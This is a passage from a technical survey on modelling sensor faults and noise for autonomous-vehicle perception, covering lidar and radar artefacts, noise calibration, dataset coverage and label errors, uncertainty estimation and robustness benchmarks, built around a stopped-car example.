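A common rule, V = 3.912/α, relates α to the visibility V, the distance at which a dark object's contrast has fallen to 2%. A coefficient of 0.02 per metre corresponds to a visibility of about 196 metres. In such fog, a driver could still make out the hatchback at 100 metres, but the lidar would lose 98% of its echo. Whether the lidar still detects the car depends on how far the echo in clear air exceeds its detection threshold.

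Strong echoes cause different errors. *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar et al., 2026) simulates lidars that detect single photons. After each detection, the detector briefly cannot register another photon. If a lot of light comes back, the early photons block the later ones and the measured distance is too short. A reflector that sends light straight back, such as the number plate or rear reflectors of a stopped car, can also spread its echo over neighbouring pixels and produce a phantom obstacle in front of the real one. Both errors make the obstacle seem nearer, so the likely result is early braking. Very dark surfaces, as well as fog, can cause missing returns.

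### Ghosts, clutter and interference in radar

Automotive radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog with little loss. Rain weakens them somewhat more, but even at a loss of 10 decibels per kilometre, the echo from a target 50 metres away would lose only 1 decibel, or about a fifth of its power.

Multipath reflections cause more trouble. The wave bounces off a guard rail, a wall or the test car itself before it returns, and the longer path delays the echo, so the radar reports a ghost object farther away than the real one. For example, if the hatchback is 50 metres away and the wave bounces off the test car and makes the round trip twice, a ghost appears at 100 metres. This ghost is harmless as long as the car brakes for the nearer object, but a bounce off a guard rail can also place a ghost in the wrong direction.

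Radar artefacts include clutter, which is unwanted echo from the road surface, rain and other surroundings. Gadd, in *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, adds speckle and ringing. A stopped vehicle is hard to separate from clutter because radar measures speed from the echo's shift in frequency, and the vehicle has the same speed relative to the approaching car as signs, bridges and the road. This helps explain why a designer might discard stationary echoes, with the consequence described in the low-sun entry.

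Interference comes from other radars nearby. Their signals can create false targets or raise the background noise until it hides a weak echo. Radars contain software to suppress interference, so how much remains depends partly on how well that software works. It also depends on traffic, so a team that tests its car alone on a track will not measure it.

### A taxonomy with 94 ways to corrupt the data

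Possenti, Cianca and colleagues organise these mechanisms by origin in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. "Exteroceptive" sensors measure the outside world. The word "fault" is broader in their paper than in ISO's vocabulary, since it includes fog and glare as well as broken parts. Their software toolkit has 94 routines that add such disturbances to recorded data:

| Category | Example | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
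|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels, a weakening laser | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Fog, glare, dirt on the sensor window | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | A sensor that has shifted on its mount | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | Lost or late images | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Combined | A cracked lens with condensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 41 | 27 | 26 |

The software category covers only programs that run inside the sensor, before any trained model receives the data. Calibration and software problems are easy to overlook because the data can look clean. If a radar's direction is off by one degree, a hatchback 100 metres away appears 1.75 metres to the side, about half a lane. At the toolkit's longest delay, camera and lidar data arrive 0.8 seconds late and radar data 2 seconds late. A car travelling at 20 m/s is then 16 or 40 metres closer to the hatchback than the data indicate.

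An earlier taxonomy by Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, includes cyber-attacks, which the newer one leaves out. Different causes can produce the same symptom, so the toolkit records which disturbance it added to each frame.

Its most useful design decision is to keep the pattern of a crack or a deposit of dirt the same for as long as the disturbance lasts, while giving transient effects a new pattern in every frame. The routines come in four severities, from mild to extreme.

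The published examples are much weaker evidence. They show one frame per sensor, and for some of the lidar and radar pictures the researchers chose the most striking of 100 random patterns. No one has calibrated the severities against damaged sensors or real bad weather, so "severe" fog does not correspond to any measured fog. The routines imitate symptoms without simulating the physics behind them. For example, the lidar fog routine removes every echo from beyond the visibility distance. At that distance, the two-way transmission factor is 0.02 squared, or 0.0004, so a real lidar could well lose its target at a much shorter distance. The paper says that the rule only sets the severity and does not model detection range. The examples therefore neither validate the realism of the disturbances nor measure their effect on a detector.

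### Fitting a noise model to recordings

A team can calibrate a model of its own sensors, starting with repeated recordings of scenes for which it knows the correct measurements, such as a dummy vehicle parked at surveyed distances of 20, 50 and 100 metres. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) calibrated a camera noise model by taking 100 images of a static scene at fixed settings and plotting the variance of the pixel values against their mean. A straight line fitted to the plot gives the two main noise terms, because its height at zero light reflects the read noise and its slope reflects the shot noise.

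Engineers next need to separate bias from random spread. Suppose the dummy is 50 metres away and a lidar measures the distance as 50.10 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. The bias is 10 centimetres, and averaging more readings will not remove it. For cameras, EMVA uses two images taken in the same light. Subtracting one from the other cancels any fixed pattern of brighter and darker pixels and leaves only random noise. Half the variance of the difference is the noise variance of one image. With a million pixels, the estimate is accurate to about 0.14%.

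The team then repeats the recordings at different distances and in different weather. For lidar, the team can estimate the attenuation coefficient, α, from the echoes. If the dummy fills the laser beam, the echo strength multiplied by the distance squared stays constant in clear air. In uniform fog, the natural logarithm of that product falls linearly with distance, with a slope of −2α. If the product drops from 0.45 of its clear-air value at 20 metres to 0.135 at 50 metres, the logarithm falls by 1.2 over 30 metres, so α is 0.02 per metre. Points that curve away from the line suggest that the fog was patchy or the detector saturated.

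Correlation between errors over time is easy to forget, and it changes how much information a recording contains. If the error in each image has a correlation of 0.9 with the error in the previous one, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further image, 300 images from ten seconds of recording contain about as much information as 16 independent ones. Measuring the correlation between errors in neighbouring pixels shows whether errors occur singly or in patches.

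The team checks the fitted model on recordings that were not used for fitting. These should come from other days and, if possible, other copies of the sensor. Holding back every tenth frame is not enough, because neighbouring frames share the same fog and dirt. The model should reproduce the bias, spread, share of missing points and length of the disturbances. A model can match the average error even if it wrongly spreads a few long blackouts evenly over the whole drive.

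Jungerman and colleagues did part of this with a commercial single-photon lidar. They automatically adjusted their simulation's parameters until its raw measurements matched real ones, which reduced the average difference between simulated and real distances. However, their dataset is indoors, and their case studies do not include controlling a moving machine. Their results are good evidence that the method works, but not that the same parameters would hold for a stopped car in fog at 100 metres.

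### Physical, simplified and learned models

Physical models simulate how light travels from the scene to the sensor. Liu and colleagues use ray tracing to calculate the light in a driving scene. They then calculate how the aperture, dust and scratches would spread a single point of light, and apply that pattern to every point in the scene. A large headlamp therefore produces a different flare from a small one. They compared simulated night images with photographs from a Google phone by eye, and found that the flare covered a very similar area.

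Ray tracing is slow, but a team does not have to repeat it for every test. Liu and colleagues render each scene separately for the sky, headlamps, street lamps and other lights. They can then mix the four results to change the time of day. Jungerman and colleagues likewise keep the rendering separate from the sensor model, so they can change a sensor setting without rendering the scene again.

Simplified models imitate the appearance of a disturbance. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) imitates sun glare on South African roads with a bright patch that fades smoothly outwards from a random point in the upper part of the image. This takes only a few operations per pixel, so it suits large datasets and perhaps even use in a moving car. Liu and colleagues object to adding ready-made flare to finished images because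 an ordinary image no longer contains the true brightness of a lamp or the sun, so the flare may be far too weak or too strong. The added flare also doesn't account for the size of the light source. These problems matter a great deal when choosing a lens, but less in a first test of whether a model stops detecting a car when the contrast drops.

Learned models turn clean images into degraded ones after training on examples of both. Some can learn to turn day into night from two collections of photographs that do not show the same scenes. Learned models need no description of the lens or the weather, and each new image takes one pass through a network, which is usually faster than ray tracing but slower than adding a bright patch. Liu and colleagues accept that the results look plausible but point out that they leave out the camera's components. A learned model can also have knowledge gaps,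 so its version of low sun on a wet road cannot be trusted if its training photographs contain no such scene.

Given these differences, a team can run a physical model on a few dozen scenes, find where a simplified model gives different results, and then use the simplified model on the full dataset, excluding or correcting those scenes. A learned model is worth the effort when the team has many recordings but no good physical description, as with the combined effects of spray and a camera's image processing.

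### Why independent Gaussian noise is a poor substitute

The simplest test adds a random number from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to every pixel. This is a fair approximation of the noise in raw images taken in moderate light, provided the spread grows with brightness, as in the smart-glasses model. It represents glare poorly. Suppose the hatchback covers 400 pixels and the random numbers have a standard deviation of 30 grey levels. Averaged over the car, they nearly cancel out and leave an error of about 1.5 grey levels. Glare that adds 30 grey levels to every pixel leaves an error of 30. Glare also only adds light, whereas Gaussian noise darkens as many pixels as it brightens.

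For a dirty lens, the difference over time matters more. On a straight road, a stopped vehicle ahead stays near the same point in the image as it grows larger. A hatchback 1.8 metres wide spans about one degree of the camera's view at 100 metres and two degrees at 50. A smear slightly more than two degrees wide over that point hides the hatchback in all 75 images that the camera takes between those distances. Independent noise changes with every image, so the model gets 75 separate chances to detect the car. A model can therefore pass the Gaussian test and still miss the hatchback for the whole approach, and a long run of missed detections is the kind that leads to a collision. A more realistic test would draw the smear once and keep it in place for the entire drive.

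## Finding what the trained model does not know

If a model misses the hatchback behind a realistic smear, the smear may have hidden too much of the car, or the model may never have learned to recognise a car from the part that remained visible. A team can't tell which from noise measurements alone, so it also has to find out what the model has learned. The easiest place to start is the model's training data.

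### Comparing the data with the operating conditions

*SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset contains the conditions, behaviours and hazards of the operational design domain. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) describes a procedure, developed for city trucks and trams, for comparing a dataset with that domain. A team using the procedure writes down the scenarios the vehicle must handle and breaks each into layers, such as the road network, roadside structures, temporary changes, moving objects and weather. It also describes the vehicle and its sensors, because a camera mounted high on a truck records the same street from a different angle than a lower camera does. The team then describes the existing recordings in the same terms, lists what is missing, records new data to fill the gaps, and repeats the comparison.

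Some gaps are much easier to fill than others. Kroth and colleagues rate the road network as easy to plan for, because a team can look up narrow junctions or cobbled streets in OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. Datasets usually label moving objects well, but a team can't plan to encounter a rare one such as a turbine transporter. Roadworks are both rarely labelled and hard to plan for. Weather labels are often missing too, and an online weather archive is only a rough substitute. Low sun is an exception, because a team can calculate its height and direction from the time, the position and the car's heading. The team can then find candidate recordings that nobody labelled and use the archive to discard cloudy days.

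Counting the images of each condition separately can hide a shortage of images that show both. Suppose a dataset has a million images, of which 2% (20,000) show low sun ahead and 0.1% (1,000) show a stopped vehicle in the lane. If the two conditions are independent, only about 20 images show both. At 30 images a second, all 20 could come from less than a second of a single approach to a stopped vehicle, so a team should count separate approaches as well as images.

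No dataset can cover every combination of conditions. Ten conditions with four possible values each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, full combinations, but only 720 pairs of values. A team can therefore reasonably require a minimum number of approaches for each pair, and require larger combinations only where its hazard table lists them.

*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures from de Gelder and colleagues. One measures how much of the operational design domain the recordings cover, and the other measures how much of the recorded driving the team's catalogue of scenarios covers. A low value on the second means the fleet has already encountered situations that are missing from the catalogue. The paper also proposes counting road contexts in a planner's training data. This would help with the top entry in the hazard table, because a dataset could contain thousands of parked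 cars but few examples of a driver braking for one.

### Missing and wrong labels

Coverage counts are reliable only if the labels are accurate. If labellers leave a distant car unmarked, training pushes the model to treat the car as background, but the image still counts towards coverage of street scenes in that weather.

Driving datasets often leave objects unlabelled. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four well-known datasets, including the driving datasets KITTI and Cityscapes, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. An expert check found that the original labels had missed 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The KITTI figure exaggerates the problem because it includes regions that the dataset's makers had deliberately marked to be ignored. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose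 class was fairly clear, the missing boxes amounted to 2.4% of KITTI's original labels and 3.6% of Cityscapes'. Wrong classes were much rarer than missing boxes. Most of the missing objects were partly hidden, crowded together or small, as a stopped car 100 metres away would be.

Label errors also distort test results. One detector trained on KITTI's original labels scored 74.7 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones on average precision, a combined measure of finding objects and avoiding false detections. Much of that drop probably comes from changes in the rules about what to label. Still, a team will not notice omissions in its training labels if its test labels have the same ones.

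Software can help find label errors, but not reliably. The best method Penquitt and colleagues tried, also one of the simplest, takes every detection that matches no label and ranks it by the detector's confidence. On KITTI it found 62% of the label errors, and 57% of its suggestions were right. On Cityscapes the figures were 44% and 28%. The method works only if the detector recognises the unlabelled object. If the team's own model has learned to treat road rollers as background, it will never flag an unlabelled roller, so the check needs a detector trained on different data. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that poor relabelling may add more errors than it removes.

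### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A team can also examine how the model reacts to individual inputs. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) treats unusual cases as sparse regions of the training data. These cases may involve a new kind of object, such as the turbine transporter, or a familiar object under unfamiliar conditions, such as the hatchback in low sun. An out-of-distribution score estimates how far an input lies from the training data.

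The simplest score is the model's highest class probability, and a low value serves as a warning. However, a network can assign a very high probability to a class even when the input shows something absent from its training data. A network computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 9 and 1 give the leading class a probability of 99.97%, and so do logits of 2 and −6.

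The energy score keeps the information that this conversion throws away. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives the formula, which for a temperature setting of 1 is

E = −log Σ e^(logit)

with the sum running over all classes. The two inputs above have energies of about −9 and −2. Higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input, so the score separates two cases that look identical in the probabilities.

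Other scores use the network's internal features, which are the numbers it computes before producing its answer. For the Mahalanobis distance, engineers calculate the average features of each known class and how much those features vary. They then measure how far a new object lies from the nearest average, in units of that variation. A deviation of 2 counts as four standard deviations in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5, but as only one in a feature with a standard deviation of 2.

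Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, adapt this distance to single objects in an image. Their method works as follows:

1. Take the features inside the detected box from the last general-purpose layer of the network. Later layers serve only the known classes and may discard whatever makes an unknown object different.
2. Measure the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest known class.
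3. Compare it only with the distances of known objects whose boxes are of similar size and also touch, or do not touch, the edge of the image.
4. Compute the rank u = (1 + k)/(n + 1), where n is the number of comparison objects and k is how many of them look at least as unusual.

If one of 999 comparison objects looks at least as unusual, u is 0.002. If the comparison objects are representative, flagging every object with u below 0.05 gives a false alarm on at most 5% of known objects in each size group. Grouping by size matters for the running example because distant cars have small boxes and could otherwise look unusual just because they are small. In one of the paper's examples, the detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with 96% confidence, but the giraffe's rank was 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse.

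The method needs no extra run of the network. With a detector trained on BDD100K, a large driving dataset, it ranked a known object above an unknown one about 95% of the time on one collection of unfamiliar images and 97.5% on another. But these figures count only objects that the detector put a box around, so objects it missed can't lower them. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined the same standard benchmark in *FindMeIfYouCan* and found that a detector trained on BDD100K reported nothing in 59% of the images in one collection.

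Those images come from general photo collections, so the 59% figure does not estimate how often a car would overlook an obstacle. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors locate unknown objects more easily when they resemble known ones, but also more often mistake them for known ones. Objects that resemble nothing in the training data tend to go undetected. A score like this might therefore flag an odd lorry that the model has labelled as a bus. That mistake is fairly harmless because the car brakes for both. The score would not flag a turbine blade that the model had treated as roadside.

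### Disagreement between models

Another way to look for knowledge gaps is to generate several answers for the same image and compare them. If the training data don't determine the answer, models that fit those data equally well may give different answers.

Engineers can use a deep ensemble to look directly for gaps in a trained model's knowledge. They train several networks on the same data, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They then run all the networks on a new image, average the predicted probabilities and measure how much these vary between networks.

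Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, which makes the network less dependent on any one unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but for Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network many times. Each run uses a different random selection and so gives a slightly different answer. The engineers treat these answers like those of an ensemble.

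In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) used ten networks for an ensemble and 50 runs for dropout. At 30 images a second, the ensemble would need 300 network runs every second and dropout would need 1,500. The ensemble also requires ten training runs and ten times the storage, whereas dropout adds nothing to either. These demands are tolerable for a search through recorded data, which can run overnight, but may not be in a moving car.

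### Splitting the uncertainty

The usual way to divide the result into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty relies on entropy, which measures how undecided a probability is. For two classes, "vehicle" and "background", with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With an ensemble of M members that give probabilities p₁ to p_M, and an average of p̄, the decomposition is

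- total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged prediction
- aleatoric part = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)]/M, the average of the members' own entropies
- epistemic part = total − aleatoric

The reasoning is that if every member is undecided, the data must be ambiguous, but if each member is sure of a different answer, the training data have not settled the matter. Three cases show how this works:

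| Scene | Members' probability of "vehicle" | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch in low sun | All 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Odd load that divides the members | Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Turbine blade that all members take for roadside | All 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The white patch and the odd load have the same averaged prediction, 0.5, and only the decomposition distinguishes them. The turbine blade is the dangerous case because every ensemble member wrongly assigns 99% probability to "background". The members agree because they all learned from the same data, with the same gap, so both kinds of measured uncertainty are almost zero. Adding more members trained on the same data won't help if they share the gap.

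### The dispute over separating the two kinds

Researchers disagree about whether the two parts measure what their names suggest, and part of the dispute is about definitions. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper mainly about language models, discusses a case very like the odd load, in which only two explanations remain and they give opposite answers. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement, but close to its minimum if it means the number of remaining explanations. A third school measures the distance from the training data, and would need to know how many similar images the model had learned from.

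Bickford Smith and colleagues, who object that the two terms carry too many meanings, treat the epistemic part of the formula as an estimate of how much unlimited further data would sharpen the prediction. The model makes this estimate from incomplete knowledge, so the estimate can be badly wrong when data are scarce. They also insist that a model's uncertainty is separate from its accuracy, which only an outside check can establish. The turbine blade in the table is an example.

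Another limit of the formula is that total uncertainty cannot exceed 1 bit when there are two classes, so when the aleatoric part reaches 1 bit, the epistemic part must be zero. If an unfamiliar vehicle stood inside the white patch, the decomposition could not fully measure both problems.

de Jong and colleagues tested the separation by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of a dataset. With less data, the epistemic estimate should rise and the aleatoric estimate should stay put. In the other, they gave a growing share of the training examples random labels, which should raise only the aleatoric estimate. Their disentanglement error compares four correlations with their ideal values:

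error = ¼ (|r(a,A) − 1| + |r(e,E) − 1| + |r(a,E)| + |r(e,A)|)

Here a and e are the two estimates, A and E are the true uncertainties, and r is a correlation. Nobody can observe A and E directly, so the researchers used the loss of accuracy in each experiment as a stand-in. A perfect method would have an error of 0.

None of the methods came close to an error of 0 across the four smaller datasets. With the entropy decomposition, the average error was 0.43 for ensembles and 0.46 for dropout. Each estimate usually responded to the change it was meant to track, but it also responded to the change meant for the other estimate. On a set of small photographs, for example, the aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew, although the photographs were no noisier.

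The epistemic estimate did better on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, where an ensemble's estimate closely followed the amount of training data and had a correlation of only 0.015 with label noise. The aleatoric estimate still had a correlation of 0.947 with the amount of data. In a separate test, starting from pretrained networks raised the error from 0.33 to 0.55. This is a problem for perception teams, many of which use such networks to save time.

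These experiments used photographs, wine measurements and brain signals rather than road scenes, and their results are averages over whole datasets, so they can't show whether the split is right for a single image. They do weaken a popular argument against the split, which is that the two estimates rise and fall together. De Jong and colleagues point out that the true uncertainties may also rise and fall together. Low sun, for instance, degrades the image and is rare in most training data, so a good method should raise both estimates.

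*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) identifies a consistent error in epistemic estimates, which can leave out a model's bias and so come out too low. A model is biased if it is wrong in the same way however often it is retrained, for example because its training favours simple answers. In the paper's demonstration, an ensemble had to learn a curve that was complicated on one side and simple but noisy on the other. The complicated side had almost no noise, but all the networks missed the curve there in a similar way. The mistakes were counted as noise, so the aleatoric estimate was too high and the epistemic estimate too low. A team that relied on such an estimate might buy a better camera when the model needed better training.

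The same paper shows that ensembles also understate ordinary variation, because their members all train on one dataset and differ only in the randomness of training. When Jiménez and colleagues trained ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets, they found more variation than a single ensemble had shown. They advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound, checking for bias separately on held-out data, and using several methods.

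Young's 2026 proof adds a harder limit. In it, a hidden coin determines the labels in place B, and data from place A never reveal the coin. The proof splits uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric, epistemic that shrinks with more data of the same kind, and epistemic that shrinks only with data from elsewhere. Ensembles can miss the third part completely. In a version of the coin problem with some label noise, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout, but the estimate from eight networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. The networks agreed because each had learned the best available answer, which was fifty-fifty. Their numbers matched the white-patch row of the table, although the uncertainty was entirely due to missing knowledge.

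This collapse happens only if training leads every network to the same best answer. Young also analyses simple linear models that can fit their training data in many ways. These models still disagree after training, by an amount that depends on their random starting values. Doubling the spread of those values quadruples the ensemble's variance, even though the data are the same. Real ensembles probably fall between these two extremes, so an epistemic estimate of 0.3 bits has no fixed meaning across training methods.

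### Using the estimates as rankings

The estimates are still useful despite these problems. A team with ten million unlabelled images and money to label ten thousand needs only a rough order of priority, and estimates that are wrong in size can still put the right images near the top.

Bickford Smith and colleagues explain why this can work. The epistemic part poorly predicts what unlimited data would achieve, but in their simple tests it better estimated how much the model would learn about its parameters from the next labelled example. In the experiments they cite, choosing new examples by the epistemic part produced more accurate models than choosing by total uncertainty.

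The best evidence from driving comes from Waymo's *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), which distinguishes rare objects, for which the model lacks data, from hard ones, which are far away or mostly hidden. It uses vehicles longer than 7 metres as a stand-in for rare objects. Of the objects selected at random, 2.6% were long vehicles. Selecting the objects on which five detectors disagreed most raised the share to 13.7%, but many of these were merely hard. Discarding objects that had few lidar points or were more than 50 metres away raised it to 24.6%. Selecting objects with a density model, which estimates how few others have similar features, gave 30.6%.

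Selecting images by disagreement found long vehicles about five times as often as chance, and adding a crude filter for measurement problems nearly doubled that rate. In the running example, though, the filter would discard a stopped transporter at 100 metres, just when the car ought to notice it, so the team would have to find it in images taken closer to it during the same approach.

An object that every member misjudges in the same way ranks at the bottom of a disagreement ranking. It therefore makes sense to combine the ranking with a distance score and to have people review a random sample of the images that both methods rate as ordinary. Engineers can also search for a known gap by name. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) used a model that links images and text to find scenes with rare objects, and improved detection of those objects with only 20%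 of the training data.

The estimates can also serve as an alarm during driving, which sets much stricter limits on computing time and false alarms.

### A practical test of cause

A high aleatoric or epistemic estimate is a hint about the cause of an error. Engineers can test it by changing the measurement and the training separately, but they should first check that the label is right and that perception missed the vehicle. Jiang and colleagues found mislabelled objects among the rarest in Waymo's data. If the vehicle was on the object list, the fault lies in a later stage of the system.

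1. Repeat the measurement. Drive the same approach again, say 20 times in similar light. Running the model again on the stored image proves nothing, because a network without dropout gives the same answer each time. If the misses come and go, random variation plays a part. If the model misses the hatchback every time, the cause is a systematic measurement error or a knowledge gap, and repetition cannot tell them apart.
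2. Substitute a cleaner measurement. Wipe the lens, shade it from the sun or mount a camera with a wider brightness range beside the old one. Shading is often the better choice, because a new camera also changes colours and sharpness, and the model may do badly simply because its pictures look unfamiliar. If the team does use a new camera, it should first check that the model performs equally well with both in ordinary light.
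3. Add relevant training data. Retrain the model with, for example, 1,000 images of stopped cars in low sun from other roads, and keep the test approaches out of the training set. Also retrain it with 1,000 randomly chosen images, so that an improvement from the mere quantity of data does not count as evidence. Repeat both with several random starting values.
4. Combine the cleaner measurement with the extra training.

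Each version of the model should also be tested on the same road with no vehicle on it. A model that has learned to report a car in every white patch would pass the test with the hatchback, but it would also brake for white patches when there is no car.

Jiang and colleagues ran a large-scale experiment similar to the training step. They compared several ways of choosing labelled objects to add to the training data, adding the same number each time, and measured the average precision for long vehicles. It was 0.355 when they chose objects at random, 0.341 when they chose ones the model had got wrong or was unsure about, and 0.483 when they chose ones the density model had picked as rare. Adding data therefore helped where the model lacked examples, but not where the main difficulty was presumably distance or obstruction. This supports the logic of the test, although the result concerns groups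 of objects and can't prove the cause of a single miss.

The number of approaches also matters. If the model originally missed the hatchback in one approach out of ten, ten successes in a row after a change are weak evidence of improvement, because a model that had not improved would still achieve them 35% of the time. It takes 29 successes in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

The white patch and the transporter in good light are clear cases, in which only one of the changes works. Mild glare on the hatchback is less clear. Suppose the team measures these shares of approaches in which the model misses it:

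| | Original camera | Shaded camera |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 40% | 10% |
| Extra low-sun images | 15% | 5% |

Together the two changes remove 35 percentage points, but the share attributed to glare depends on which change the team makes first. Shading the camera first removes 30 points, and retraining then removes another 5. Retraining first removes 25 points, and shading then removes another 10. Averaging the two orders gives 20 points for shading and 15 for training, but this is an accounting convention and doesn't establish how much each cause contributed.

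If sensor noise and missing knowledge acted separately, shading the camera would lower the error by the same number of points before and after retraining. If the two reductions differ by more than chance would explain, the causes interact. Neither cause then has a definite share of the error, and the team should record the error as a joint effect of this glare and this version of the model.

The two causes can also interact so that fixing either one alone does not prevent the failure. For example, a system might miss a turbine blade in strong glare. Shading the camera would not be enough, because the model does not know the blade's shape, and extra training would not be enough, because the glare hides that shape in the image. A team that tried only one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither the camera nor the training was to blame, and would have to test both changes together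 to find that both were.

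## Testing with corrupted sensor data, from recordings to a real car

Driving repeatedly toward a parked hatchback in low sun can take a team weeks, because the sun is low only briefly each day and dazzles a camera only when the sky is clear. It is quicker to record the approaches in ordinary light and add the glare with software. Engineers call such a controlled change to sensor data a perturbation, whether it imitates noise, weather or a fault. The same software can alter live images from a moving car's camera. Tests on recordings are much cheaper than tests on a moving car, but they have predicted poorly what happens on the road.

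### From the hazard table to the road

A team can work through six steps:

1. Choose perturbations that match rows of the hazard table. Low sun calls for added glare, insects on the lens call for a smear that stays in place, and mild glare calls for lower contrast. Some rows have no matching perturbation. The missing link between a stopped vehicle and braking, the unlabelled road roller and the turbine transporter all need new scenes, not noisier ones.
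2. Set severities in units that someone could measure on the road, such as a contrast between hatchback and road of 17%, 8%, 4% and 2%.
3. Define the clean baseline. Run the unaltered recordings first, and compare the results with the hatchback's true position as well as with the model's own clean output. If the model misses the hatchback with and without glare, a comparison of outputs alone shows no change. *DRIVE-C* (2026) offers driving clips in matched clean and degraded pairs for this purpose.
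4. Run the perturbed recordings at every severity. This is an open-loop test, because the model's output does not change what it sees next.
5. Replay the recordings on the vehicle's own computer and time the perturbation. At 30 images a second, it has 33 milliseconds per image. If it takes 300, a car at 20 m/s reacts to images that are 6 metres out of date, and the test measures the delay instead of the glare.
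6. Drive slowly in a controlled place with the perturbation running, a soft dummy in the lane and a safety driver who can see the real road. This is a closed-loop test, in which each steering error changes the next image.

### What the metrics leave out

No single number covers all of this, and each of the common ones has a blind spot:

| Test | Metric | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
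| Recording | Mean squared steering error | Average squared difference from the clean steering command | One violent command among thousands of good ones |
| Recording | Retention | Share of objects detected in clean data that the system still detects | Phantom objects, and real ones already missed in clean data |
| Recording | Average displacement error | Mean distance between the planned path and the one a human drove | Whether the planned path hits anything |
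| Driving | Completion rate | Share of the route driven before a failure | Near misses |
| Driving | Cross-track error | Sideways distance from the clean path | Failed runs, if the average excludes them |
| Driving | Steering jitter | Average change between successive steering commands | A smooth drift out of the lane |

Combined scores can be worse because they can rate a drive with infractions the same as a safe stop. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) tests driving with a corrupted camera, a corrupted lidar or both, using the driving score from CARLA, a widely used open driving simulator. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. A car that completes 90% of the route with a factor of 0.6 scores 0.54, and so does a car that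 stops safely after 54% of the route, although these would be opposite results in the running example.

*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found a problem with the comfort score in Bench2Drive, the dominant closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end models. Across eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. A corrected version reduced the correlation to 0.06. Corrupting the camera input until the car stopped moving would probably have improved the original score.

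### Why "severity 3" means little

Most benchmarks number their severities from one to three or one to five, and the numbers have no fixed meaning. *RoboBEV* (2023), a benchmark for models that build an overhead view of the road, set its levels to avoid drastic losses in performance because such losses might have prevented reliable conclusions. That makes sense for comparing models, but a safety team needs to find the severity at which drastic losses begin, and it can't do so with a scale that stops below that point.

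Performance can also drop sharply from one level of corruption to the next. The driving model in *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) had an average path error of 0.39 metres on clean images, 0.39 in mild darkness and 0.40 in medium darkness. At the hardest setting, the error rose to 0.91 metres and the collision rate rose from 0.14% to 0.46%. A team that tested only mild and medium darkness would have missed this drop in performance.

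A higher severity level does not always mean a harder test. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests general models that combine images and text, an effect like looking through patterned glass did the most damage at its lowest setting. Teams also can't compare the same level across perturbations. *AegisBench* (2026) tested how well detectors find people from the air through smoke and dust. At the highest level, the two left almost the same image contrast, but one detector found 39% of the people through the smoke and only 6% through the dust.

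Physical units help with some of this because readers can relate them to a real road. They also make mistakes easier to spot, as a recent fog test described below shows. Whatever the units, averaging over severity levels is misleading. If a model misses the hatchback only at the highest of five levels, its average miss rate is 20%, and adding five more easy levels would halve that without changing the model. The level at which the model first misses the hatchback is more useful.

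### Benchmarks of perception

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) provided an early standard set of 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data for testing driving systems. Later researchers have reused many of them. Benchmarks of this kind test detection on recordings, so they can't show whether a missed object would have affected how the car drove.

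Researchers then tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, introduced DriveBench, a set of 19,200 images and 20,498 questions, and used it to test 12 models under 15 corruptions. Most models seemed very robust. On questions about what the car would do next, people's scores fell from 69.5 on clean images to 54.1 on corrupted ones, while the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 45.4 to 44.3.

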